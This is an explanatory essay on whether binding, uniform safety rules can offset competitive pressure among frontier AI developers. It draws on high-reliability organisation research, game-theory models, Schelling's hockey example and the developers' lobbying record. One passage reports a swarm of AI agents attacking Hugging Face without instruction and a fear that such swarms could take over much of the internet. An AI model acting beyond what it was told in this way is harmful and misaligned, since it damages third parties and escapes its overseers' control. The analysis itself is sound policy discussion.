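# Binding safety rules for all AI developers as a remedy for competitive pressure

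## The argument, its premises and the terms it uses

Companies that develop the most capable AI models compete for customers, investors and staff, and some of them say that this competition puts firms that spend more time on safety at a disadvantage. A firm that spends two extra months testing a model may fall behind a rival that does not. One remedy would be a law that puts the same safety duty on every competitor, so that no firm falls behind by meeting it. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, made this argument in September 2025 when it endorsed SB 53, a California bill on large AI developers that became law later that month. Anthropic wrote that without the bill, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that the bill would give them "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional".

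That claim covers only disclosure. The bill required large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, to report on their risk assessments before deploying powerful new models, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. It did not require models to pass any test. Anthropic also said that the requirements formalised what it and many competitors already did, so there was little difference in burden to even out among those firms, and the main effect on them would be to stop any one from abandoning the practice later. A law that made developers hold back a finished model would be a much harder test of the argument. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a scheme for government approval of frontier AI (models at or near the highest capability of the day), applies the same reasoning to rules that strict. It describes competition between domestic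 developers as rewarding those that skimp on safety, and direct regulation as the main remedy.

### High-reliability organisations and their shelter from competition

The question also arises from research on high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than an outsider would expect. Many of the organisations studied had no competitors that could take their business while they took precautions, but AI developers do. The argument is that if the law made every rival pay for the same precautions, a developer could afford them even in a crowded market.

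In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Karlene Roberts recounts how she and her colleagues at Berkeley began this research in the mid-1980s with three cases: the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, and the Californian utility PG&E's nuclear power plant at Diablo Canyon. They wanted to know how organisations with so many chances to fail had not failed. *The Resilient Organization* (Boin and van Eeten, 2013) lists what the researchers found in common. All the organisations had high technical competence. Everyone knew which events must never happen, and the organisations had elaborate procedures to prevent them. In an emergency the formal hierarchy gave way to small teams, and the culture made each person responsible for speaking up about safety.

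None of the three organisations had to compete for customers. The Navy and the aviation authority are arms of government. Diablo Canyon's owner did sell electricity, but Boin and van Eeten explain that before 1996 large integrated utilities in California charged retail prices under a cost-based regulatory system. Such a utility could hope to recover the cost of a precaution from its customers without losing them. Schulman (2021) adds that public dread of events such as a radiation release does not fade between accidents, so these organisations enjoy lasting financial, political and regulatory support for putting safety ahead of efficiency. A rule that merely equalised costs among AI developers would not provide that support.

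It is uncertain how much of these organisations' safety record is due to their shelter from competition. Roberts concedes that most of the research starts by picking organisations that already look reliable, which makes it hard to tell what caused their reliability. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) criticise the definition of high reliability. They argue that almost any hazardous operation still in business would pass an early test by Roberts, which counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. They add that safety was the only or main goal of most of the organisations studied, whereas most firms exist to make and sell something. One of their examples also suggests that shelter from competition is not enough to ensure safety. NASA had no market share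 to defend, yet the need to justify its budget pushed it to launch space shuttles faster, with less time for maintenance and testing.

Competition does not always destroy reliability either. Theorists expected reliability to suffer when governments broke up integrated monopolies and opened their markets. *Systems that Should Have Failed*, by de Bruijne and van Eeten, examines two operators after such a change. California's grid operator got through the electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001 with rolling blackouts on eight days, 27 hours in all, which was within the normal range for the old utilities. The Dutch mobile operator KPN Mobile completed a rising share of calls from 1996 to 2001, while its customers multiplied sevenfold and fierce competition forced it to cut costs. But the grid operator ran closer to failure than before, with more overloaded lines, and it had no rivals itself, since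 the competition was among the generators that sold power across its grid. KPN did have rivals, but a dropped call is not a catastrophe. The two cases make it doubtful that shelter from competition is strictly necessary, but they do not show that a firm can manage a catastrophic hazard safely while competitors undercut it, that is, win customers, investors or a lead by skipping a measure the firm pays for.

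Binding rules that substitute for shelter from competition would solve only part of the problem. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies this research to AI, warns against treating a safety culture as a component that a company can install. Such a culture lets a junior operator overrule a senior one when safety requires it, but someone still has to do so. Similarly, a law might remove a reason to rush, but the developer's staff would still have to use the extra time well.

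### The five premises

To get from competitive pressure to a safer industry by way of the law, the argument needs five premises.

1. Safety measures cost a developer ground against its rivals.
2. Neither restraint by one firm nor agreement among firms cures this.
3. A binding rule on all competitors removes the relative cost.
4. The rule's content tracks real safety and goes on doing so.
5. The rule reaches every competitor that matters.

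The loss in premise 1 is the competitive disadvantage, in time, money or product quality, that a firm takes on when it adopts a safety measure its rivals do not. *Certified Safe* gives the example of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, pressing its safety team to rush a model's testing to meet a launch date. This is good evidence that the testing was rushed, but weaker evidence for premise 1, because a company may rush to meet a date for its own reasons. If a firm would have rushed even without rivals, there is no competitive disadvantage for a rule to remove.

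Testimony from inside the industry supports the part of premise 2 about restraint by one firm. By late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported at the time that they thought no lab could step back alone under "intense competitive pressure". The part about agreements rests on the idea that, without a penalty, each party has an incentive to break its promise quietly while the others keep theirs.

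Premise 3 uses the terms "binding" and "uniform". A rule is binding when the law backs it with a penalty or with the power to stop an activity. A speed limit is binding, while a resident's sign asking drivers to slow down is not. A rule is uniform when it sets the same requirement for every competitor within its scope, as when every restaurant in a city must keep its meat below the same temperature. Such rules take several forms, including licensing and certification. Under licensing, a firm must have an authority's permission before it builds or operates something, just as a learner must pass a driving test before driving alone. Certification is an official finding that a particular design or product meets a set standard, as shown by the approval mark on a child's car seat.

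Many binding rules set a safety floor, a minimum level of safety that a firm must reach and may exceed. A floor puts competitors on equal terms only for the precautions it requires, so a developer that wants to do more still faces the problem in premise 1. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes competition among frontier developers as a race to the bottom and proposes raising the floor indirectly. The state would require these developers to insure against catastrophic risks, and the insurers would require minimum precautions. The duty to insure would be binding and uniform, but the precautions might differ between insurers.

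Premise 4 can fail from the start or over time. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or part of it, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, as when the owners of a town's existing taxis run the licensing board and turn away every new driver. Regulatory lag is the delay between a change in a technology and the matching change in the rules, as when electric scooters fill the pavements of a city whose traffic code covers only bicycles and cars. Anthropic conceded the second danger in its endorsement of SB 53, which asked that regulators be able to update the rules as AI advances.

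Anthropic also made a concession on premise 5. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and Anthropic accepted that some powerful models might fall below that threshold. The gap in coverage is wider outside California and the United States. Axios reports that American developers and policymakers fear China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone. This problem is called leakage, the movement of an activity or market share to firms or countries that a rule does not cover. For example, leakage occurs when drivers who live near a border cross it to buy fuel where the tax is lower.

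Each premise can fail on its own, with different consequences. If premise 4 is false and the first three are true, the law lets developers compete on equal terms but does very little for the public. If premise 5 is false, careful firms may lose business to careless ones that the law does not reach, which is the problem it was meant to solve. If premise 1 is false, there are still other reasons to regulate, including that an AI accident may hurt people who never chose the risk.

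### Absolute and relative cost

The word "relative" in premise 3 matters because developers still have to pay for safety under a rule. Suppose that two developers each plan to release a model on 1 March, and that a serious test for dangerous capabilities takes six weeks and $20 million. If only one runs the test, it launches six weeks after its rival and spends $20 million that its rival does not. This difference is the relative cost. If the law makes both run the test, both launch in mid-April and the difference disappears. Each still bears the absolute cost of $20 million and six weeks of lost sales, however many firms the rule covers.

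A developer may therefore have good reason to resist a rule even if it doesn't change the developer's position against its rivals. The gap in the example also closes only because both firms pay the same amount. If one firm has revenue in the billions and the other is a start-up, $20 million is a minor expense for the first and perhaps a year's budget for the second, so the same requirement would remove the old relative cost but create a new one.

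### Schelling's hockey players

The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) opened *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with a case in which a rule seems to remove almost all of the competitive disadvantage of taking precautions. After a stick badly injured the head of the Boston Bruins player Teddy Green in 1969, *Newsweek* asked why professionals still played without helmets. Many players believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One said that it was foolish not to wear one, that he didn't "because the other guys don't", and that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. Another, Don Awrey, vowed after seeing Green's injury that he would wear one whatever anyone said, but Schelling noted that he did not.

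A column in the Taipei Times (2005) explains why hockey players went without helmets. A bareheaded player may see and hear a little better, which raises his team's chance of winning. Once everyone else follows, the advantage disappears and only the danger is left. The column also says that players almost always vote for a helmet rule in secret ballots, but it cites no ballot. Schelling relied on one man's remark, which *Newsweek* took to sum up the feelings of many. Players also had reasons besides competition to go bareheaded. The Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity, and others feared ridicule. A company that blames its rivals for its haste may likewise have other reasons for it.

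The hockey example has an obvious weakness as a guide to AI, because hockey players share one league and one referee. The league can bind every opponent they will meet, and the referee can easily see who isn't wearing a helmet. AI developers work under different governments, and an outsider cannot tell by looking whether a company tested its model properly. For most of his analysis, Schelling assumed that people can see what others choose, which he called a special case and often an especially easy one. He also assumed that everyone is in the same position and faces a yes-or-no choice, but developers differ in size and can do more or less testing.

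AI developers also differ from players under a helmet rule in how they gain and who gets hurt. One side wins a match only if the other loses, so the players as a group give up almost nothing under a helmet rule. An AI developer earns money from a useful model even if a rival's is better, so a delay for the whole industry takes some of that money away. A player without a helmet risks his own head, which gives him a personal reason to want the rule, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe model could fall on strangers.

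Another of Schelling's examples, international limits on whaling, is closer to the difficulty in premise 5. He observed that if enough ships outside the agreement hunt without limit, whalers who limit their catch will be no better off for it, however many of them there are.

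## What AI developers have said and how they have lobbied

AI developers give three reasons for wanting binding rules, often in the same document. The first is that a rule on every firm stops careless firms from undercutting careful ones. The second is that rules protect the public from the least careful firm, which is a reason to have them even if careful firms never lose business to careless ones. The third is that one national rule would be cheaper to follow than fifty state rules. If every large developer sells its models in all fifty states, the differing state laws burden each of them and give none an advantage. A company could therefore want a national law to replace the state laws while doubting that competition harms safety at all, and it might be content with a weak one.

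### From licensing to disclosure

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known early request for regulation when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Answering a question from Senator John Kennedy, he proposed a new federal agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licences of developers that broke safety standards (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*). He also wanted companies to test models internally and externally before release and publish the results (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

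Altman told the senators that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models", according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. He thought that oversight should concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, and GeekWire noted that OpenAI was one of them. Licensing those companies might also have stopped them from undercutting one another, but he based his argument on the danger of the models.

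By March 2025, the top AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to promoting the policies they needed to keep growing and to beat China, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, spoke to Axios two months after Donald Trump returned to the presidency.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 that September gave all three reasons. Besides a level playing field, Anthropic wanted developers to answer publicly for their safety commitments or pay penalties, and it said that frontier safety was better handled by the federal government than by "a patchwork of state regulations". It backed the state bill anyway, arguing that AI would advance before Washington reached agreement. Its objection to a patchwork was therefore not decisive, at least for a bill that mostly wrote its existing practice into law.

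### The turn to binding regulation

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went well beyond disclosure and proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. He explained that he had not asked for this earlier because in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He argued that a detailed law written then might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure first, so that legislators could later target risks that had become visible.

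Amodei thought that this moment had come. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that convinced him that frontier models posed a cyberattack threat to banks, infrastructure and national security. In that essay he argued for binding regulation as protection, and he based its timing on evidence of danger rather than on any new pressure from rivals.

OpenAI followed with its own call for mandatory rules on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that AI that speeds up AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asked Congress to legislate before it adjourned. In an interview four months earlier, he had said that AI companies needed "light regs" and contracts from the government, as paraphrased in Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026).

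Lehane wrote that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules and that democratically accountable standards should replace these. He also argued that safeguards help to sell AI, because people and institutions will not adopt a technology they do not trust. This reason applies regardless of what rivals do. He wanted the states to converge on common safeguards that Congress could later write into national law, which he called "reverse federalism". His concern about competition was that a law might weaken it, and he wanted the duties to fall only on a handful of well-resourced laboratories so that start-ups would be exempt. He did not argue that careful firms lose ground to careless ones.

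Amodei did make that argument three days later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" and called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. He had been persuaded because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He thought a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

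Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with access close to that of an employee, and asked governments to make rivals do the same. Limits on the pace of development would require coordination among companies, some of it legally difficult without government help. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that the only thing Anthropic had promised to do by itself was to let others watch it, and that slowing down always depended on someone else. One would expect this position from a company that believes the argument, but also from one that would rather not slow down.

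Altman agreed about the pace but was less insistent on waiting for others. Constantin (2026) reported a few days later, in *Sam Altman*, that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. If a leading company can do that for long, not just for a few weeks after an embarrassing incident, restraint by one firm is more feasible than the argument for a binding rule assumes.

### Two proposals on 30 November

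Amodei and OpenAI's leaders both returned to the subject on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law that would, among other things, require developers to assess risks, undergo audits and slow the use of new models to build their successors. He repeated that competition drives a race to the bottom, but he also described an opposing force, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He wrote that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

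If this works as Amodei describes, some safety measures help a firm attract staff and customers, and competition spreads them without a law. This is plausible for practices that job candidates can see and care about, but less plausible for a costly delay that outsiders may never hear of. The only evidence for the mechanism is Amodei's account of his own company's recruiting. He did not think it was enough either, and wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves as a complete solution, a passage thezvi highlighted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

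In the passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei also said that he had publicly fought a 2025 attempt at preemption, which would have stopped states from making their own AI laws without putting any federal law in their place. He now wanted any federal bill to be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted companies that obey the new law to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Both positions would leave Anthropic with costs that a company looking only for cheap compliance would try to avoid.

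*People must remain in control of the future*, the post by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, contains the company's clearest statement of the competition argument that year. They praised competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, but they wanted limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and proof of adequate safeguards before each step up in capability. They wrote that shared standards were essential to let progress continue without "putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*).

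OpenAI's leaders did not ask for a law in the November post. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* noted that the post, unlike Amodei's essay, did not mention legislation or any role for the US government. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, described the proposal as one for AI laboratories to agree on. OpenAI had asked for a binding law in September, mainly to protect the public, but in November it used the competition argument to support standards that it did not say should be binding. If the danger is that a cautious firm loses to an incautious one, a standard that the incautious firm can ignore does not remove it. Lehane had written in September that industry standards would complement federal rules, not replace them, so OpenAI may have intended both, but its leaders did not connect the two.

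### The lobbying record

A company's position on a particular bill is better evidence of what rules it would accept than its general calls for regulation, which commit it to little. The main example before 2026 is California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols before training them and submit to outside audits. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its author, Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, obtained several, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though Anthropic was not certain. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it that September.

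OpenAI's objection is hard to reconcile with a strong belief in the competition argument. A California law can bind every developer that does business in the state, including all of OpenAI's main American rivals, so SB 1047 would have imposed the same duties on them without any action by Congress. A company that feared undercutting above all would have had reason to support the bill. Anthropic has been more consistent, though not entirely. A year after giving SB 1047 lukewarm approval, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the bill, and nine months later Amodei was asking for mandatory tests and a power to block releases. He explained that the risks had become clear in the meantime, which fits the dates, but any company that wanted to delay strict rules until it was ready to meet them could give the same explanation.

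Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022, before Altman appeared in the Senate. The company urged them not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk under the EU's AI Act, a label that carries legal duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. This position did not directly contradict Altman's, since he wanted licences only for models above a certain level of capability, and a company could honestly think that GPT-3 fell below it. But OpenAI was asking for lighter duties on the products it was selling than on models still to come.

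In September 2026 Lehane announced OpenAI's support for four California bills and acknowledged that the company had previously declined to endorse some of them. He wrote that it had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities we have seen". The admission was unusually frank, but OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the bills. The legislature had already passed all four, so their text was settled and only the governor's signature remained. Two set rules for organisations that assess or audit AI, one protects children who use companion chatbots, and one requires gene synthesis companies to screen their orders. As Lehane described them, none would by itself make OpenAI delay a frontier model.

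The industry has funded both sides. Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns for a light national framework and against a patchwork of state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. He co-wrote a post about protecting cautious developers, but he was also a leading donor to a campaign against the state laws that were then the closest thing to binding rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards, and in June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the proposals that Anthropic published with his essay.

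A company can also support a law without complying with it in the intended spirit. Anthropic wrote a separate safety framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping its older Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi takes this as proof that the company will make one submission for the law and another "for real". The reason could be innocent, since lawyers tend to draft cautiously when a document carries penalties. But if even a company that campaigned for the law writes a separate version for it, legally requiring a voluntary practice may produce a less thorough version of it.

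### Objections from Meta and the White House

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, instead sees having many competitors as a protection. In an open letter of July 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he defended models that anyone may download and modify, as Meta's Llama models then were. He argued that such models would be safer than closed ones because many outsiders can examine them, and that wide access would stop a few companies from gathering too much power. This view led Meta to oppose SB 1047, which it feared would discourage developers from releasing models that others could alter. In July 2025 Meta also refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the AI Act.

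Zuckerberg's case is also commercial, since free models weaken rivals that charge for theirs. His point about scrutiny is still serious, because outsiders can test a downloadable model without its developer's permission. But they can examine it only after its release, and a developer in a hurry can release an open model too early just as easily as a closed one, so his point does not answer the claim about undercutting. OpenAI, which sells closed models, partly accepted the objection in September. Lehane wrote that most open models compete on cost and control, not at the frontier, and that frontier rules should not become a way of regulating them.

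President Trump rejected the call to slow down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This objection accepts that developers are racing but treats the race between countries as the one that matters. A rule that slows every American company equally leaves their positions relative to each other unchanged but slows the United States relative to China. Developers could accept that delay because they would all share it, but on Trump's view it makes the rule harmful. Alberto also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which had the opposite complaint that Amodei's proposal was an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

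Trump's administration has accepted some safeguards. Amodei credited it with an executive order that gave the government a larger role in AI, and he later noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Trump and six technology companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed that accord on 29 September. Trump described it as an agreement to "self-police", the Associated Press reported, and no law enforces it. The administration and Amodei therefore disagree partly about whether to make such practices compulsory. If the competition argument is right, a voluntary version will weaken as soon as one signatory finds it too expensive.

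### What a change of position shows

Both OpenAI and Anthropic hardened their positions when they had other reasons to do so. OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. After such an incident, a company would ask for stronger rules whether it had learned something frightening or feared blame and hoped to shape the law before its critics did. The timing is therefore poor evidence for either motive.

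OpenAI's earlier change is more informative. Growing capabilities can explain why it asked for mandatory rules in 2026, but not why the industry's requests for regulation had faded by March 2025, since models had become more powerful after Altman's testimony. A better explanation is that a new administration had taken office that wanted growth and a lead over China. This suggests that OpenAI's public position depends on politics as well as evidence.

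For Anthropic, the suspicion concerns its share offering. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that the company had confidentially filed a draft prospectus by the time of Amodei's September essay. Infobae, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it was seeking a $2 trillion valuation. Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the common readings of the essay. A promise to slow down is an odd way to attract investors, who want revenue soon, but a warning that AI is becoming dangerously powerful also advertises the product, and a reputation for care may reassure business customers.

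Anthropic had already listed its shares when Amodei published Part 2; the Bulgarian news site Actualno reported in *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) that the listing took place earlier in November. A wish to sell the shares at a high price therefore cannot explain why he then made more detailed demands. He also announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model until January, a delay that sets the company back whatever its rivals do. Other self-interested motives remained possible. Anthropic had released new frontier models that same month, and Actualno linked the essay's timing to the Democrats' takeover of Congress in January 2027, when a company with a draft law ready might have more influence over the final one.

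The competition argument could be sound even if every developer that makes it is insincere. Motives still matter because developers are the main source of evidence for the pressure they say they are under, and blaming rivals excuses their own haste. Their claims about that pressure therefore need support from other evidence. Motives also matter because developers will lobby over the details of any law they have asked for in general terms. Lehane promised that OpenAI would support serious proposals "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed". A federal bill that could hold back one of OpenAI's own models would test that promise far better than the four California bills did.

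## Why a firm may be unable to pay for safety alone

Whether competition forces developers to hurry depends on how much a firm loses by being careful when others are not, and on whether firms could solve the problem among themselves without a law.

### A two-firm example

Suppose two developers each choose to be either careful, testing a model fully before release, or fast, skipping some of the tests. The invented payoffs below stand for everything a firm cares about, including profit, reputation and the expected cost of accidents. Firm A's payoff comes first in each cell.

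| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | 40, 40 | 20, 60 |
| Firm A is fast | 60, 20 | 35, 35 |

If Firm B is careful, Firm A gets 40 by being careful too and 60 by being fast. If Firm B is fast, Firm A gets 20 by being careful and 35 by being fast. Firm A therefore does better by being fast whatever Firm B does, and Firm B faces the same choice. Both end up with 35, although each would get 40 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the same term for the AI companies' position. Trust does not help the two firms, because Firm A gains 20 by being fast if it is certain that Firm B will be careful, but only 15 if Firm B is fast.

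Now suppose that accidents cost a lone fast firm more, because its customers can leave for the careful rival and a court can ask why it skipped a test that the rival ran. Its payoff falls from 60 to 35, and the other payoffs stay the same. If Firm B is careful, Firm A now gets 40 by being careful and only 35 by being fast, so neither firm has a reason to abandon mutual care. If Firm B is fast, Firm A still gets 35 by being fast and only 20 by being careful. Mutual care and mutual speed are therefore both stable, and which one the firms reach depends on what each expects of the other. If Firm A believes that Firm B will be careful with probability p, its expected payoff is 40p + 20(1 − p) from being careful and 35 from being fast, so being careful is better only when p is above 75%.

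The example leaves the payoff for two fast firms at 35 because their unhappy customers would have no safer firm to go to. If accidents also took 25 from each firm in that case, each would get 10. That is less than the 20 a firm gets by being careful alone, so care would be the best choice whatever the rival did. A large enough fine could have the same effect. Premise 1 therefore requires both that safety costs money and that careless firms escape much of the cost of their accidents.

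### Conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, analysed the general form of this game in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They identified five conditions that make a firm more willing to be careful, and each corresponds to a number in the example.

| Condition | What it means in the example |
|---|---|
| High trust | Each firm thinks it more likely that the other will be careful |
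| Shared upside | Two careful firms get more than 40 each |
| Low exposure | A lone careful firm gets more than 20 |
| Low advantage | A lone fast firm gets less than 60 |
| Shared downside | Two fast firms get less than 35 each |

The conditions work together. In the version of the example where a fast firm always gets 35, suppose a lone careful firm gets 30 instead of 20 because some customers value safety and stay with it. A firm then needs to be only 50% sure, not 75%, that its rival will also be careful before care becomes the better choice.

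Market pressure, legal liability and regulation can all change the payoffs in this way. Askell and colleagues thought these pressures were the most likely reason drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They expected the pressures to be weaker for AI because buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who didn't buy the product, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company responsible can pay.

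They also conceded that the race might not exist. A race requires an advantage in being first, and in many markets the follower does better because it can copy the leader's research and learn from the leader's mistakes. If that is true of AI, a careful firm loses little by arriving late. Repeated dealings also help, since a firm that expects to face the same rival for years has more to gain from a reputation for keeping its word. But real firms choose among many degrees of care, may cut corners without meaning to, and can't be sure what a rival has done, which makes trust harder to build than in a game with two clear options.

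### The race to build the first AI

The two-firm example takes the size of the payoffs as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the conditions of the race determine each team's level of safety. Each of n teams has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

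The race also depends on enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing to a successful rival. At e = 0, the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team draws its capability at random from a range whose maximum is μ. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can gain a great deal by skipping precautions when μ is small.

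In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. More teams (n) and more enmity (e) both lower s.

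The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum of 1 and μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team can see the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins, and the safety level it chooses equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, which measures how much each team minds another team winning. A leader with a close rival therefore takes few precautions. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

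Frontier developers resemble the teams in the dangerous version of the model. Amodei has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and they can compare released models on public tests. Some disclosure may still be harmless. Askell and colleagues argue that a firm builds trust by being open about its intentions and conduct, which is different from telling rivals how capable its next model will be. A law requiring that openness could help even if disclosing capabilities made the race worse.

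The model also shows why a uniform rule is attractive. If an authority could hold every team at s = 1, every score would fall by the same amount, so the most capable team would still win and the risk of disaster would be zero. But this assumes that the authority can measure s and that every team obeys. The race in the model ends, whereas real developers may go on racing indefinitely. The model also leaves out everyone except the teams. Outsiders would bear much of the harm from a real disaster, so a real firm might take even more risk than the model predicts.

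Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts (2020) reached a more cautious conclusion about regulation in *To Regulate or Not*. In their evolutionary model, developers copy strategies that have worked well for others. When the race can be won soon, developers that ignore precautions win it, which can make regulation worthwhile. But what suits each developer conflicts with what is best for society only under certain combinations of risk and timing. In a long race, society can sometimes do better if developers take more risk, and in those cases a rule that forces them to be careful does harm. In the two-firm example, a law that made both firms careful would likewise leave them worse off if they got 45 each when both were fast and nobody else was hurt.

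### Evidence that care costs a firm ground

None of these models shows what the real payoffs are. Decisions that require a company to give something up are better evidence of them than its speeches. One such decision is Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on which safeguards its models need. Anthropic had pledged in the policy to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

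This is the competition argument written into company policy, since a firm can stop for a while without losing its place only if it is far ahead. The decision also exposed Anthropic to criticism, because it presents itself as the careful developer. In June it explained its reasoning in an essay that *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes at length. Anthropic wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is", and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

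Anthropic gave investors a similar account before it listed its shares on 19 November. In a draft prospectus that Wang and Soni (2026) read in September for *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, the company described safety work as "resource-intensive" with unclear returns, and said it had to divide limited funds among safety, computing power and expensive staff. It added that new models drive usage and revenue, and that overlapping releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". In the version filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company also claimed that it would lose to rivals if it did not develop AI that helps to build its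 successors.

Such warnings are weaker evidence than they look, because a prospectus lists what might go wrong so that investors can't later complain that they weren't warned. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The filing shows that Anthropic thought a loss possible, but it gives no estimate of the loss's size.

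Two pieces of evidence suggest how much a company loses by holding back a model. Tech Trenches quotes a post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The estimate is his own and he was defending his company's record, but it does describe the loss from a single decision. Anthropic's revenue also grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi considers slow for the company. He connects the slow growth with a period in which Anthropic's models compared poorly with those of its rivals, though he mentions claims that the season played a part. If customers respond to quality within a few months, a company left with an older model because of a delay should lose sales.

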